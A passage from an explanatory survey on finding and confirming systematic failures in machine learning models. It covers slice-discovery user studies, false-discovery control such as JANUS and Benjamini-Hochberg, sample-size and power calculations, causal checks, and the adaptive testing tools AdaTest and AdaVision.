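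The check has a weakness that favours the participants. Johnson and colleagues call the matching photos a new sample, but they drew them from the same test photos that the tools had searched, so a sample could include some of the slice's own errors.

### How often the hypotheses were correct

Of the 136 hypotheses, 70 were correct. The team repeated the check in two other ways, and the table shows the share of correct hypotheses under each.

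| Matching photos | Compared with | Random errors | PlaneSpot | Domino | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest to the description (main method) | 100 typical photos of the object | 35% | 49% | 73% | 51% |
| Closest to the description | All photos of the object | 20% | 41% | 53% | 37% |
| Closer to the description than to the object's name alone | All photos of the object | 48% | 67% | 89% | 68% |

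The method in the last row found more matching photos, so the team could score 160 hypotheses, but it also tended to pick photos that were harder for the model. The tools rank in the same order in every row, but the overall share ranges from 37% to 68%, so "about half" is a rough figure and the ranking is better supported than the percentages.

In the main analysis, only Domino's lead over random errors was statistically significant. It stayed significant when the team moved the 20-point threshold anywhere between 10 and 40 points. PlaneSpot's 14-point lead over random errors and Domino's lead over PlaneSpot could both be due to chance.

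A third of the hypotheses based on random errors were correct, which is plausible because a group with a high error rate also turns up often in a random sample of errors. In the invented road-sign example, snowy stop signs account for 160 of the 500 errors, so 20 random errors would include about six of them, enough for an attentive reviewer to notice the snow. A team without a slice discovery tool can therefore still learn something by reading through its model's mistakes.

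### Why a coherent slice can mislead

*Coherence* is how well the examples in a slice fit one property that a person can name. Johnson and colleagues measured it by counting how many of 20 photos participants said matched their own description. Participants matched an average of 12.9 photos for the tool Domino and 12.8 for the tool PlaneSpot, compared with 8.8 for random errors. They also found the tools' slices easier to describe.

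But coherence did not predict whether a hypothesis was correct. The number of matching photos had a correlation of 0.08 with the size of the performance gap and 0.06 with whether the hypothesis counted as correct, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Neither correlation differed significantly from zero. Hypotheses that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photos were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all hypotheses from the two tools. Domino's and PlaneSpot's slices were also equally coherent on average, but led to correct hypotheses at quite different rates.

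The likely reason is that the tools select errors. Suppose 600 of the road photos show a stop sign with a pedestrian nearby, and the classifier reads 576 of them correctly. Its accuracy on this group is 96%, slightly better than its overall 95%. But the 24 photos it misread look alike and share an error, so a tool may well group them into a slice. The table compares such a slice with one drawn from the snowy stop signs.

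| | Stop signs with pedestrians | Stop signs in snow |
|---|---|---|
| Photos on the reviewer's screen | 20 | 20 |
| Photos that fit the description | 20 | 20 |
| Errors among the photos on screen | 18 | 18 |
| Photos in the whole group | 600 | 400 |
| Accuracy on the whole group | 96% | 60% |
| Performance gap | −1 point | 35 points |

Reviewers see the same screen for both slices. A reviewer who writes "fails on stop signs with pedestrians" describes the photos accurately but is wrong about the model. Reviewers could discover this mistake only from the 576 photos the model read correctly, and the slice contains just two of them.

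A description can also be correct but score poorly for coherence. If a reviewer sees 20 random errors and writes "stop signs in snow", the description is correct even though it may fit only six of the photos.

Coherence may still be useful, since with about 85 hypotheses from the two tools, the data are compatible with correlations of up to roughly 0.3. Some coherence is also necessary, because nobody can name what a random jumble has in common. But the result shows that a good fit can't replace testing the model on the whole group.

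Newer tools still tend to rely on something like coherence. *HiBug2* had four practitioners rate its slices for coherence, coverage and utility, and utility included whether a slice matched the failures they expected. That rewards plausible slices, whether or not they are true. Konforti and colleagues score a slice by the extent to which its members come from the same known error slice. They acknowledge that this may favour several small slices over fewer large ones, but argue that small slices can isolate distinct failures within a broad group. That argument works on a benchmark, where researchers already know which groups fail. In a real audit, a small, very uniform set of errors could just as easily be the pedestrian slice.

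### Why reviewers disagree

All three participants who saw one of PlaneSpot's slices wrote that the model fails on broccoli on pizza. Across the 40 slices from Domino and PlaneSpot, the three people who saw each slice all gave the same description for only 25%, two agreed for 45%, and all three differed for 30%.

These figures may even overstate the agreement. Two annotators judged which descriptions meant the same thing, and the team counted a pair as equivalent if either annotator thought so. The annotators disagreed on 22 of the 48 pairs counted this way. Descriptions in ordinary language can be ambiguous. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a model that fails on stop signs "far away from the camera", where two people could easily sort the same photos differently.

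Two reviewers can describe a slice differently and both be right, because a tool can merge several failures into one slice. If a slice mixes snowy signs with signs behind branches, and each reviewer may name only one concept, one might name the snow and the other the branches. People also bring different knowledge to the same pictures. *VISLIX* (2025), which introduced a tool for inspecting models that locate objects in photos, describes three driving-industry experts looking at a slice of airport scenes. All three accepted the tool's explanation, which attributed the errors to trucks, aircraft and luggage carts. One also noticed cars that the model had found and the human labeller had missed, so some of the model's apparent errors were labelling mistakes.

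Johnson and colleagues suggest using the disagreement by having several people describe a slice and discuss their descriptions. They did not test this, and discussion could lead a group to settle on the most confident person's idea. It seems safer for reviewers to write their hypotheses separately first and for the team to test each distinct one. If only one person interprets each slice, the team may never hear the alternatives.

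### How far the results apply

The participants were students looking at everyday things like giraffes and broccoli. Experts in a specialised field might do better because they know which details matter, like the radiologist who spotted the role of chest drains, or worse if they see the patterns they expect. The study can't show which. Its sample is also effectively smaller than 136 hypotheses, because each participant wrote 12 and each slice received three. The hypotheses are therefore not all independent, though the significance tests appear to treat them as if they were.

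The display may matter more than the choice of participants. People saw 20 photos in a fixed grid and could not look for others, so the study measured first impressions. Several asked for more photos, and one wanted to retrieve other images to see "how good my label (hypothesis) was". Later tools let reviewers search, revise and look again, which may help them do better.

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment directly, but later work has taken up parts of it. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) cites the finding that models often do not underperform on the whole group that a discovered slice suggests. It introduces SemSlicer, a tool that takes a written description and tries to collect every matching example, including those the model got right. Its developers present it as a complement to slice discovery, which supplies the hypotheses that SemSlicer helps check.

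Software can also write the first description. In *DiScErN*, Menon and Srivastava (2024) had two language models propose and refine descriptions of a text classifier's errors, using examples from outside the cluster to make them more precise. People understood the failures over 25% better from these descriptions than from examples in the clusters. That is encouraging for text, but a clear description can still be wrong about the cluster as a whole, and people may be more willing to believe it because it is clear.

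### Showing reviewers evidence against their ideas

Johnson and colleagues' most specific proposal is to show reviewers *counter-evidence*, examples that contradict their hypothesis. Most tools for checking an idea retrieve examples similar to those that already support it. This can reinforce *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for evidence that one is right. A reviewer who wrongly suspects that pedestrians cause a model to misread signs, and asks for more misread signs with pedestrians, will find some and become more confident. Seeing a few signs with pedestrians that the model read correctly would raise doubts.

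Slyman, Kahng and Lee (2023), in *VLSlice*, built a similar tool to find social biases in models that match images with text. In one example, a user examines which photos of people CLIP associates with the word "CEO" and collects photos of people with glasses, which score high. When the user asks for similar clusters, the tool returns more men with glasses, who also score high. When the user asks for "counterfactual" clusters, which resemble the collected photos but score low, it returns women with glasses. The user's slice had covered only some of the people who wear glasses, so the explanation "glasses" was at best incomplete. In a study with 22 people, VLSlice helped users build varied and coherent slices quickly, but Johnson and colleagues found that coherence indicated almost nothing about correctness.

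Letting reviewers test ideas does not help much if the tool mainly shows them errors. In *VISLIX*, one expert wondered whether snow made a car detector worse, searched for cars in snowy weather, and adjusted a slider that sets how closely an image must match. The resulting slice had eight missed cars and five false alarms. Its reported accuracy figures imply only three correct detections, so the model found three of 11 cars, compared with 78% of cars overall. The expert concluded that snow can affect the model. That may be true, but the display marked only misses and false alarms, and the expert set the slice's boundary while looking at the display, which can make almost any slice look weak.

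Other recent methods add the missing comparison. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* inspected images from each slice alongside images from the rest of the data. It also reports that Domino's top slice contained 64% of all the objects the model had missed, and argues that one concept is unlikely to explain so many errors. *GH-ESD* scores how strongly each object fits a written hypothesis, including objects the model got right, and then checks whether errors become more common as the fit increases. For example, if snow causes the errors, the model should get signs buried in snow wrong more often than signs with a light dusting.

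None of this shows that counter-evidence makes reviewers more accurate. The closest experiments test a different task, making predictions with a model's help, and their results conflict. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) asked 302 people to judge whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. One group saw the model's answer and the evidence behind it. Another saw the evidence for and against all three prices but not the model's answer. The people who saw all the evidence made better-calibrated judgements. When the model was wrong, their answers matched its answer 53% of the time, compared with 74% in the group that saw its answer.

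Hiding the model's answer, rather than showing opposing evidence, seems to account for almost all of that drop. A third group saw only the evidence behind the model's answer, with the answer itself hidden, and agreed with the model's mistakes 54% of the time. Showing evidence for every option did reduce how often people rejected the model's correct answers, from 41% to 24%. In a follow-up, the evidence for one house strongly favoured the wrong price, and everyone who saw the evidence for all three prices chose that price.

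*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no significant benefit from giving people evidence for and against a conclusion. In the experiment, 375 people estimated how likely it was that each of four strangers earned more than the median income. Some could press buttons to see the evidence on each side, but only 63% of them looked at both sides every time. On average, the group with buttons did slightly worse than people with no help, and people shown both sides automatically did slightly better, but neither difference was significant. The low use of the buttons is a reason for slice tools to show counter-evidence by default, though that alone may not be enough.

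Language models need similar prompting. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) gave 11 of them a classic psychology task, in which they had to discover a hidden rule about sets of three numbers by proposing sets and learning whether they fit. If the rule is "any rising numbers" and the guess is "even numbers that go up by two", trying 8, 10, 12 will seem to confirm the guess, while trying 1, 5, 20 would show that it is wrong. The models often proposed sets that fitted their guess. Instructions such as to consider counterexamples raised the average rate at which they found the rule from 42% to 56%.

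A slice tool could also show too many successes. The classifier reads most snowy stop signs correctly, so a screen full of those successes would make a real failure look like a false alarm. Reviewers need to see successes and errors in their true proportions, and they would if tools returned a more representative sample of each group, as Johnson and colleagues also suggest. A random sample of 20 snowy stop signs would include about eight errors, and one of 20 stop signs with pedestrians would include about one error.

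## How is a suspected failure confirmed before anyone acts on it?

Search tools check many groups and show reviewers only the worst, so a group can look bad by chance even when reviewers see its successes and errors in their true proportions. Confirming a failure therefore requires enough fresh examples to tell a real gap from bad luck. Finding the cause of the gap requires a different kind of test.

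### Why the worst of many slices looks worse than it is

Suppose a tool checks 40 independent slices of 30 images each, and the model's true error rate is 5% on all of them, so there is no weak slice to find. The average slice contains 1.5 errors, but about 6% of slices contain four or more, an error rate of at least 13%. On average, about 2.4 of the 40 will therefore look weak by chance, and the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.94⁴⁰, or about 92%.

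If the team collected 30 new images for the worst slice, it should expect 1.5 errors again. Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*. *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (2026) describes it in clinical trials, where researchers who pick out a group of patients because a treatment's effect looked extreme there tend to overestimate that effect. Even when a failure is real, a slice at the top of the list probably got there partly through bad luck, so its gap will usually shrink on new data.

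A *p-value* is the probability of a result at least this extreme if nothing is wrong. In the example, four errors have a p-value of 0.06 and five have a p-value of 0.016. Researchers often accept anything below 0.05, which is reasonable for one slice chosen in advance. But as *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) points out, 20 independent tests at this level have a 64% chance of producing at least one false positive, and 100 have a 99% chance. *GH-ESD* requires both significance and a strong link between the hypothesis and the errors, with a rank correlation of at least 0.5.

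The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard correction from 1995, limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false findings among those reported. It sorts the L p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than q × rank / L, and reports everything up to that point. With 40 slices and q = 10%, if only one slice stands out, it needs a p-value of at most 0.0025 to be reported. Six errors in 30 images give 0.0033, so the slice would need at least seven. The correction can therefore miss real failures, since a slice with a true error rate of 15%, three times the normal rate, would produce seven or more errors only about 15% of the time.

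### JANUS: comparing suspicions with shuffled labels

*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) proposes a procedure called JANUS for deciding which suspected patterns to report. It starts from a list of yes-or-no properties of the examples, called *descriptors*. The auditor must settle the list before looking at the errors used to test it.

They tried it on Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, with 160 questions they wrote. Each question asks for a renewal code hidden in a set of linked tables. In the easy version, one table links a project directly to its code. In the hard version, the model has to look up the project's vendor, then the vendor's subsidiary, then the subsidiary's code. Ten descriptors covered features such as whether a question had this long chain, whether it started from a staff badge instead of a project, and whether the tables contained rows that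 were easy to confuse. Some descriptors combined these features.

JANUS randomly divides the examples into a discovery set and a holdout set, here 80 questions each. On the discovery set, it calculates each descriptor's *lift*:

lift = error rate with the property − error rate without it

It then creates *decoys*. To make one, it takes a descriptor and shuffles its yes and no labels among the questions. The group sizes stay the same, but any remaining link with the errors is an accident. The decoys' lifts therefore give an idea of how large a difference chance can produce. For any threshold τ, JANUS counts the real descriptors R(τ) and the decoys D(τ) whose lift is at least that large in either direction, and estimates the *false discovery proportion*:

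FDP(τ) = (L / K) × D(τ) / max(1, R(τ))

L is the number of real descriptors and K the number of decoys, so the numerator estimates how many real descriptors would pass by luck. JANUS picks the smallest threshold at which the whole fraction is 10% or less. In this audit, with 10 descriptors and 200 decoys, six descriptors passed, all with lifts of about 25 points or more. At most 12 decoys had lifts that large, because (10 / 200) × 12 / 6 = 0.10.

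The last step uses the holdout set. JANUS confirms a pattern if both groups have enough examples, the difference has the same direction as before, and it is at least ten percentage points. All six patterns passed:

| Property of the question | Errors with it | Errors without it | Lift, discovery | Lift, holdout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long chain | 65.0% | 7.5% | +67 points | +48 points |
| Long chain, starts from a badge | 72.5% | 24.2% | +55 | +42 |
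| Long chain, starts from a badge, confusable rows | 70.0% | 31.4% | +44 | +34 |
| Long chain, confusable rows | 62.5% | 27.5% | +27 | +42 |
| Long chain, tables written as running text | 57.5% | 29.2% | +27 | +30 |
| Needed rows near the ends of the tables | 22.5% | 50.0% | −25 | −30 |

The first five are probably one failure. All involve the long chain, and in several errors the model returned a vendor or subsidiary key, as if it had stopped partway along it. Counting them as five separate problems would overstate how much a team had found. The researchers had built in the long chain as a difficulty, so the result shows that JANUS can recover a very large effect known in advance. The biggest lift shrank from 67 to 48 points on the holdout set, as the winner's curse would predict, though the three smallest grew.

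JANUS confirmed no failures on two public benchmarks. The model answered 84 of 150 questions correctly on MuSiQue, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs, and 56 of 115 on a sample of the shorter questions from LongBench v2, a multiple-choice test about long documents. None of the 7 descriptors for MuSiQue or the 41 for LongBench v2 passed the first threshold. SliceLine, run on the same answers, returned groups with error rates of up to 57% on MuSiQue and 93% on LongBench v2, and a team might well have started trying to fix them.

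A separate run on LongBench v2 shows that a large observed difference can mean little. Of 34 descriptors, 20 had a lift of at least ten points in the discovery set, but only one of those lifts exceeded 95% of the decoys' lifts. The model's error rate on questions matching that descriptor was 36 points lower in the discovery set, but the difference was only 5 points in the holdout set.

### A standard test raises fewer false alarms

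To measure false alarms, Repantis and colleagues shuffled the model's errors among the questions, so that any pattern found would be false, and repeated the whole audit 50,000 times. They ran the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure with the same descriptors and holdout check, setting q at 10%. The table shows how often each method reported at least one false pattern.

| Audit | Benjamini–Hochberg, before holdout | after holdout | JANUS, before holdout | after holdout |
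|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked tables | 5.4% | 1.4% | 11.0% | 3.3% |
| MuSiQue | 6.6% | 1.6% | 9.9% | 2.6% |
| LongBench v2 | 4.6% | 1.4% | 23.0% | 8.5% |

JANUS did worst on LongBench v2 because it had only 100 decoys for 41 descriptors. With those numbers, a single descriptor passes only if its lift is larger than every decoy's, since even one decoy with an equal or larger lift would raise the estimate to 41%. But if no pattern is real, the largest lift still belongs to a descriptor rather than a decoy about 29% of the time (41/141). The measured rate is somewhat lower, probably because the descriptors overlap. With 1,000 decoys, the share of audits with a false confirmed pattern fell from 8.4% to 3.7%.

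Benjamini–Hochberg also selected the same six patterns in the linked-tables audit and none on the benchmarks. A team with a fixed list of yes-or-no properties therefore has little reason to prefer decoys, and Repantis and colleagues don't claim that theirs are better. The holdout check is more valuable, because it removed 63% to 76% of the false alarms whichever method came first.

### How many examples are enough?

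A cautious test can also miss real failures. *Power* is the probability that a test detects a difference that exists. Repantis and colleagues estimated it by simulating audits of the same sizes. Each simulation had one true pattern, with an error rate of 40% when the property was absent and a higher rate when it was present. When the true difference was ten percentage points, JANUS confirmed it in only 1.5% to 3.7% of the simulations. Power reached 80% only when the difference was about 36 or 37 points for the linked-tables and MuSiQue set-ups, and 46 or 47 for LongBench v2. The empty results on the two benchmarks therefore don't rule out quite serious weaknesses.

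How large a sample would detect a ten-point gap? For a single hypothesis chosen in advance, tested at the 0.05 level with 80% power, a standard approximation is

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² / δ² × [p₁(1 − p₁) / π + p₀(1 − p₀) / (1 − π)]

Here n is the total number of examples, δ is the gap, p₁ and p₀ are the error rates inside and outside the slice, and π is the slice's share of the data. With error rates of 50% and 40%, the formula gives:

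| Slice's share of the data | Total examples needed | Of these, in the slice |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 770 | 385 |
| 10% | 2,170 | 217 |
| 4% | 5,100 | 204 |
| 1% | 19,800 | 198 |

Testing 40 hypotheses at once, with the 0.05 divided equally among them, roughly doubles these numbers.

The total number of examples needed grows very fast as the slice gets rarer, but the number needed from the slice itself levels off at about 200. So a team that suspects a failure in a rare group should collect examples of that group rather than enlarge its test set at random. Large failures take far fewer examples to confirm. If the road-sign classifier misreads 40% of snowy stop signs, 15 fresh photos of them would include three or more errors 97% of the time. At the ordinary 5% error rate, that would happen less than 4% of the time.

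JANUS requires an observed gap of at least ten points on the holdout set. A true gap of exactly ten points will fall below that minimum about half the time, however many examples there are. Catching ten-point gaps reliably requires a lower minimum.

These calculations also assume that the examples are independent. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, examined a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. A model that misunderstands a passage tends to get several of its questions wrong, and accounting for this made the standard error, a measure of uncertainty, about three times larger. Standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so this is like having a ninth as many questions. A team that takes 200 pictures of snowy signs on one winter drive has the same problem.

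Subasi and Chudziak (2026), in *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?*, describe a real audit with low statistical power. They retrained a published classifier that flags harmful TikTok videos and tested it on 790 clips. It wrongly flagged 16.7% (2 of 12) of harmless clips whose language the software could not identify, compared with 8.7% (4 of 46) of harmless English clips. With so few clips, their simulation put the power of this comparison at about 11%. The true gap would have had to be roughly 36 to 41 points for the power to reach 80%.

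They then looked at an earlier stage, where they could use all 790 clips. The classifier reads only the first 64 word fragments of a clip's speech and on-screen text. It read 57% of the text in a typical Vietnamese clip and 76% in a typical English clip, a difference that was narrowly significant after correction for multiple tests. Checking a stage with more data makes sense when there are too few decisions to test, but it can't establish whether the lost text changes any decisions. Nobody has shown that it does, and wrongful flags were only about one percentage point more common for Vietnamese clips than for English ones.

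### Does the property cause the errors?

Confirming that a model does worse on certain inputs doesn't show why. Snow often comes with poor light, so a classifier may fail on snowy stop signs because of the light rather than the snow. The team could confirm the gap on any number of new photos, then add training pictures of snow taken at noon, without fixing the failure. To find the cause, the team has to change one property of an input and keep the rest the same.

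Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, test how far models that answer questions about images rely on the surrounding scene to decide whether an object is present. They erase the object from a photo, leave the things that usually accompany it, and ask the model whether the object is there. Because the erasing might confuse the model, they also ask about an unrelated object that is absent from the same edited photo, and subtract the error rate on that question from the error rate on the first. As a further check, they made placebo edits, which shifted two models' answers by about a tenth as much as erasing the object did.

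Edited images are artificial, so results on them may not carry over to real ones. A related test measured how many extra errors models made when a misleading word was pasted onto photos. For nine models not used to design the measure, the ranking closely matched a ranking by how often real stickers fooled them, with a rank correlation of 0.93.

Text is harder to edit without changing something else. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) studies *reward models*, which score a language model's answers as a stand-in for human judgement. If the negative film reviews in a data set also contain more typos, comparing the average scores of positive and negative reviews mixes the effect of sentiment with the effect of typos. A language model asked to reverse a review's sentiment tends to correct the typos as well, so comparing the original with the rewrite has the same problem. *RATE* therefore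 rewrites each negative review as positive, then rewrites the result as negative, and compares the reward model's scores for the two rewrites. Both have their typos corrected, so the main remaining difference is sentiment. The method assumes that the side effects of rewriting are the same in both directions and that the reward model doesn't treat them differently in positive and negative reviews.

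Experiments of this kind can weed out explanations that people have already accepted. For *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 11,225 errors that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, made on questions about images. They asked GPT-4o which errors came from a misleading feature, such as an umbrella that suggests rain on a sunny day. GPT-4o flagged 1,717, and human annotators accepted 194 of these. The team then generated ten images with each suspected feature and ten without, and kept the 124 cases in which the feature lowered accuracy by at least 30 points for at least one of three models. More than a third of the explanations the annotators had accepted failed this test.

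Some of the 124 may also be false. If a model is right 70% of the time with or without the feature, its accuracy on two sets of ten images will differ by at least 30 points in the suspected direction about 11% of the time. If three independent models are tested and only one has to show such a gap, the chance rises to 29%. This is a smaller version of the 40-slices problem, and the remedy is to generate more images for each case.

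### Removing the effect of format

Sometimes the suspected cause is a matter of form, such as length or layout, and the auditor has only the scores. A common remedy, *residualization*, is to predict each score from the surface features and subtract the prediction:

adjusted score = score − part predicted from surface features

Weon and Kang (2026), in *When Residualization Helps an Audit*, tested when this works. They prepared four solutions to each of 353 programming problems (correct and buggy, with and without comments) and had a public reward model score all 1,412. They ran the code to determine which solutions were correct. Comments don't affect how code runs, so any difference in score between the commented and uncommented versions of the same program had to come from format.

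| Comparison | Original score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of adding comments to correct code | +0.083 | −0.041 |
| Effect of adding comments to buggy code | +0.154 | +0.035 |
| Correct minus buggy, both without comments | +0.158 | +0.160 |
| Correct minus buggy, both with comments | +0.087 | +0.084 |
| Prefers plain correct code to commented buggy code | 50.7% | 58.6% |
| Prefers commented correct code to plain buggy code | 61.5% | 55.0% |

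The reward model did no better than chance when the buggy program had comments and the correct one didn't. Subtracting the format component made the effect of comments statistically indistinguishable from zero and barely changed the credit for correctness. Correcting for length alone increased the effect of adding explanatory comments to correct code from 0.08 to 0.62, because the model rewarded some kinds of comment and penalised others. Even the fuller correction didn't transfer well to three other styles of edit. It overcorrected the effect of one, reduced the effect of another and amplified the effect of the third.

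Here the researchers controlled the format themselves, and the results were much less encouraging with ordinary data. On questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension data set, Weon and Kang defined a slice as the examples that a predictor using only surface features got wrong. Residualization raised the AUC on that slice from 0.706 to 0.882, but lowered it on all the data from 0.932 to 0.836. Part of the gain comes from how they chose the slice. In a simulation where the score did not depend directly on format, the slice's AUC still rose from 0.903 to 0.987, while the overall AUC fell from 0.973 to 0.748.

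The danger is greatest when format and quality are correlated. If most correct programs have comments, a score that tracks correctness will also appear to track comments, and adjusting for comments will remove some of the score's ability to track correctness. When Weon and Kang selected solutions so that the two coincided completely, the adjustment cut by 27 to 33 points the rate at which three language models acting as judges preferred the correct solution. In a further simulation, an equally harmful adjustment passed every preliminary check. A reviewer therefore cannot determine from the audit's statistics whether length or comments are a distraction or part of what makes an answer good. Weon and Kang recommend reporting any gain on the slice together with the loss on the full data, and never replacing the original score.

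### What the reviewer has to decide

JANUS tests only the descriptors on its list, so a failure that nobody proposed goes undetected. The reviewer also has to define each descriptor before seeing the results. "Snowy" could mean snow on the sign, on the road or in the air, and a reviewer who tries all three and reports the worst has run three tests. If a hypothesis fails on the holdout set and the reviewer rewords it to fit, those examples have become discovery data, and the reviewer needs fresh examples to confirm the new version. Johnson and colleagues also reused discovery data in their check.

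Someone also has to choose the smallest gap that matters. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, audited COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, for 58 groups defined by race, gender and age. They flagged a group only if the evidence indicated that its false positive rate was more than five points above average, which is stricter than requiring an observed gap of five points. Suppose the road-sign team tolerates a gap of ten points and tests 100 fresh photos of snowy stop signs. If the classifier misreads 17, its error rate on these photos is 12 points above its overall rate of 5%, but the true gap could plausibly be as small as 6. If it misreads 25, the observed gap is 20 points and the true gap is probably at least 13, which is good evidence that the true gap exceeds the limit.

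The strength of evidence needed to confirm a failure depends on how much harm a mistake would do. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) gives one test for formal findings, where wrongly declaring a violation has serious consequences, and another for early warning. The first keeps false alarms rare, while the second accepts more of them near the tolerance limit in order to miss fewer real violations. Cherian and Candès chose to tolerate some false flags because they judged that wrongly certifying a model as fair does more harm.

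A rough calculation can help a team decide whether to act now or wait for more evidence. If missing a failure would do 20 times as much harm as a needless fix, acting is worthwhile whenever the probability that the failure is real exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5%. By that standard, a hospital that suspects its classifier of missing untreated collapsed lungs should restrict the classifier's use while it collects more X-rays, even if the first test is inconclusive. A team that suspects a failure on blurry photos in a holiday album can wait for the second test, because missing that failure would do little harm.

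## What does a reviewer gain by steering the search?

Domino and SliceLine run from start to finish before anyone looks at the results. Other tools pause after each round so a person can say which failures are real and where to look next. In controlled studies, people who steered a search this way found failures several times faster than people who wrote their own tests. Reviewers can also test a model on situations missing from the team's data, such as snow when all the road photos come from a warm country. However, people tend to steer towards what they already have in mind, so the search can miss other failures.

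### Writing tests together with a language model

AdaTest, the tool by Ribeiro and Lundberg, divides the work between a language model and a person. The model can quickly write hundreds of test sentences, but many are invalid. The person judges which tests are valid, which takes less time than writing them.

A test consists of an input and an expectation about the output. For a model that labels text as positive, neutral or negative, one test is that "I am a racial minority" should not come out as negative. The test's *failure score* is the probability that the model assigns to "negative", so a near miss scores higher than a clear pass. Users sort tests into topics, like files into folders. Each round works on one topic:

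1. AdaTest picks seven tests from the topic and puts them in a prompt for GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020. It favours tests with high failure scores and puts the highest last, where they influence GPT-3 most.
2. GPT-3 writes more tests of the same kind, typically 25 to 150.
3. The model under audit answers them all, and AdaTest sorts them by failure score.
4. The user looks at the top few, accepts the valid ones and may group them into a new subtopic. The accepted tests can then go into the next prompt.

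In one session, Ribeiro and Lundberg started from tests on sensitive subjects that Microsoft's commercial sentiment model had passed. The first round produced the failure on "I am a racial minority". It also produced "I'm tired of being silenced", which the user rejected because that sentence really is negative. Without such rejections, the search would move towards sentences that the model classifies correctly.

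A user who starts without a failing test can still reach one in small steps. One user began with "This is not good", which the model gave no chance of being positive. The model's confidence in "positive" rose to 0.28 for "I didn't think the pizza was any good" and to 0.94 for "I didn't think the eggs were very good". A search that always builds on its best results can get stuck on one type of sentence, so AdaTest adds random noise to the scores, randomly skips a quarter of the tests, and penalises tests that resemble those already in the prompt.

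Ten people with a background in machine learning tested the sentiment model and an autocomplete model using AdaTest and CheckList. In CheckList, users write sentence templates and software fills the gaps. The participants had eight minutes for each topic and started with four passing tests. After the researchers removed invalid tests and near-duplicates, they counted about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList.

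CheckList had already tested the same sentiment model on the same topics and found error rates of 4% and 0% on two sets of tests. The participants still found many failures on those topics. For example, the model recognised "I really liked this place" as positive but called "I really like this place" neutral. A model can pass nearly every sentence that a template produces and still fail on small variations. But as with ProbeLLM, finding many failures doesn't show how often the model fails.

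In the second study, 24 people with no technical background looked for acceptable political statements that Perspective, a tool that scores comments for toxicity, would wrongly flag. For each topic, they first spent five minutes with an improved version of Dynabench, an interface in which users type their own sentences and see the model's answer. They then spent ten minutes with AdaTest and found about ten times as many failures per minute. Because AdaTest always came second, they had already practiced with the model. Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that this practice explains at most a factor of 2.5, which would still leave a fourfold gain.

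Teams can reuse the topics on other models. When Ribeiro and Lundberg ran the tests from the Microsoft session on Google's sentiment model, most topics exposed failures immediately. The immigration topic did not, but a single round of new suggestions found failures there too.

### Searching five billion images

AdaVision, introduced in *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022), applies a similar loop to images. It takes its test images from LAION-5B, a collection of five billion web images with accompanying text. When a user types "stop sign", AdaVision retrieves the images whose CLIP embeddings are closest to that of the phrase. The user marks the model's answers on some of them as pass or fail, and marks irrelevant images as off-topic.

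The next query blends the words with the failures found so far. AdaVision draws up to three on-topic images at random, giving image j the weight

wⱼ = 1 − yⱼsⱼ

where yⱼ is 1 for a pass and −1 for a fail, and sⱼ is the model's confidence in its answer. An image that the model got wrong with 90% confidence has a weight of 1.9, and one that it got right with 90% confidence has a weight of 0.1. AdaVision is therefore 19 times as likely to draw the failure. It mixes the embeddings of the drawn images into one, q_image, and combines this with the embedding of the words, q_text:

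q = [sin((1 − λ)θ) / sin θ] · q_image + [sin(λθ) / sin θ] · q_text

Here θ is the angle between the two embeddings and λ is a random number between 0 and 1. At λ = 0, AdaVision searches for images like the drawn ones, and at λ = 1 it searches using only the words. At values in between, it favours images that fit the words and resemble earlier failures. If the first few failures show snow, later rounds will return more snowy stop signs, even though nobody typed "snow". The user can then rename the topic.

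After every round, AdaVision trains two small classifiers on the user's labels. One moves likely failures to the top of the screen, and the other moves likely off-topic images to the bottom. GPT-3 suggests new topics in response to prompts, such as a request for conditions that would make a stop sign hard to see.

Forty people who had taken a graduate course in machine learning or a related field tried the tool on an image classifier, Google's object detector or a captioning model. Each did one round of 15 to 20 minutes with the full tool and one without its adaptive features. They found close to twice as many failures with the full tool. A topic counted as a bug once it contained eight or ten failures, depending on the task. With the full tool, 28 people found at least one bug and 12 found two or more, compared with 16 and 1 without the adaptive features. They discovered, for example, that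 Google's detector missed stop signs partly covered by snow.

The simpler version had no blended queries, no automatic labels and no suggested topics, so the user study can't show which of these helped. In a separate experiment on 12 topics, where one of the researchers labelled all the images, blended queries found more failures among 100 images than the words alone.

### Do the failures recur on new images?

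Eight or ten failures in a topic prove little. ViT-H/14, the classifier in the user study, misclassified only 1.3% of ordinary images of the objects that Gao and colleagues later used in a comparison with Domino. Even at that rate, it would misclassify about ten of 750 images, and AdaVision can search through five billion, so the topics still need to be tested on new images.

For this test, Gao and colleagues chose six categories from ImageNet: bananas, brooms, candles, lemons, sandals and wine bottles. AdaVision's users and Domino each supplied five descriptions per category. Gao and colleagues captioned Domino's clusters in two ways, by filling in templates and by using a captioning model. They then retrieved new images for each description and labelled the first 50 that fitted it, leaving out any that AdaVision's users had already seen. The table gives the average failure rates for ViT-H/14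 and for ResNet-50, an older and weaker classifier.

| Source of the description | ViT-H/14 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Category name only | 1.3% | 15.7% |
| Domino, templates | 8.6% | 20.4% |
| Domino, captioning model | 7.3% | 25.5% |
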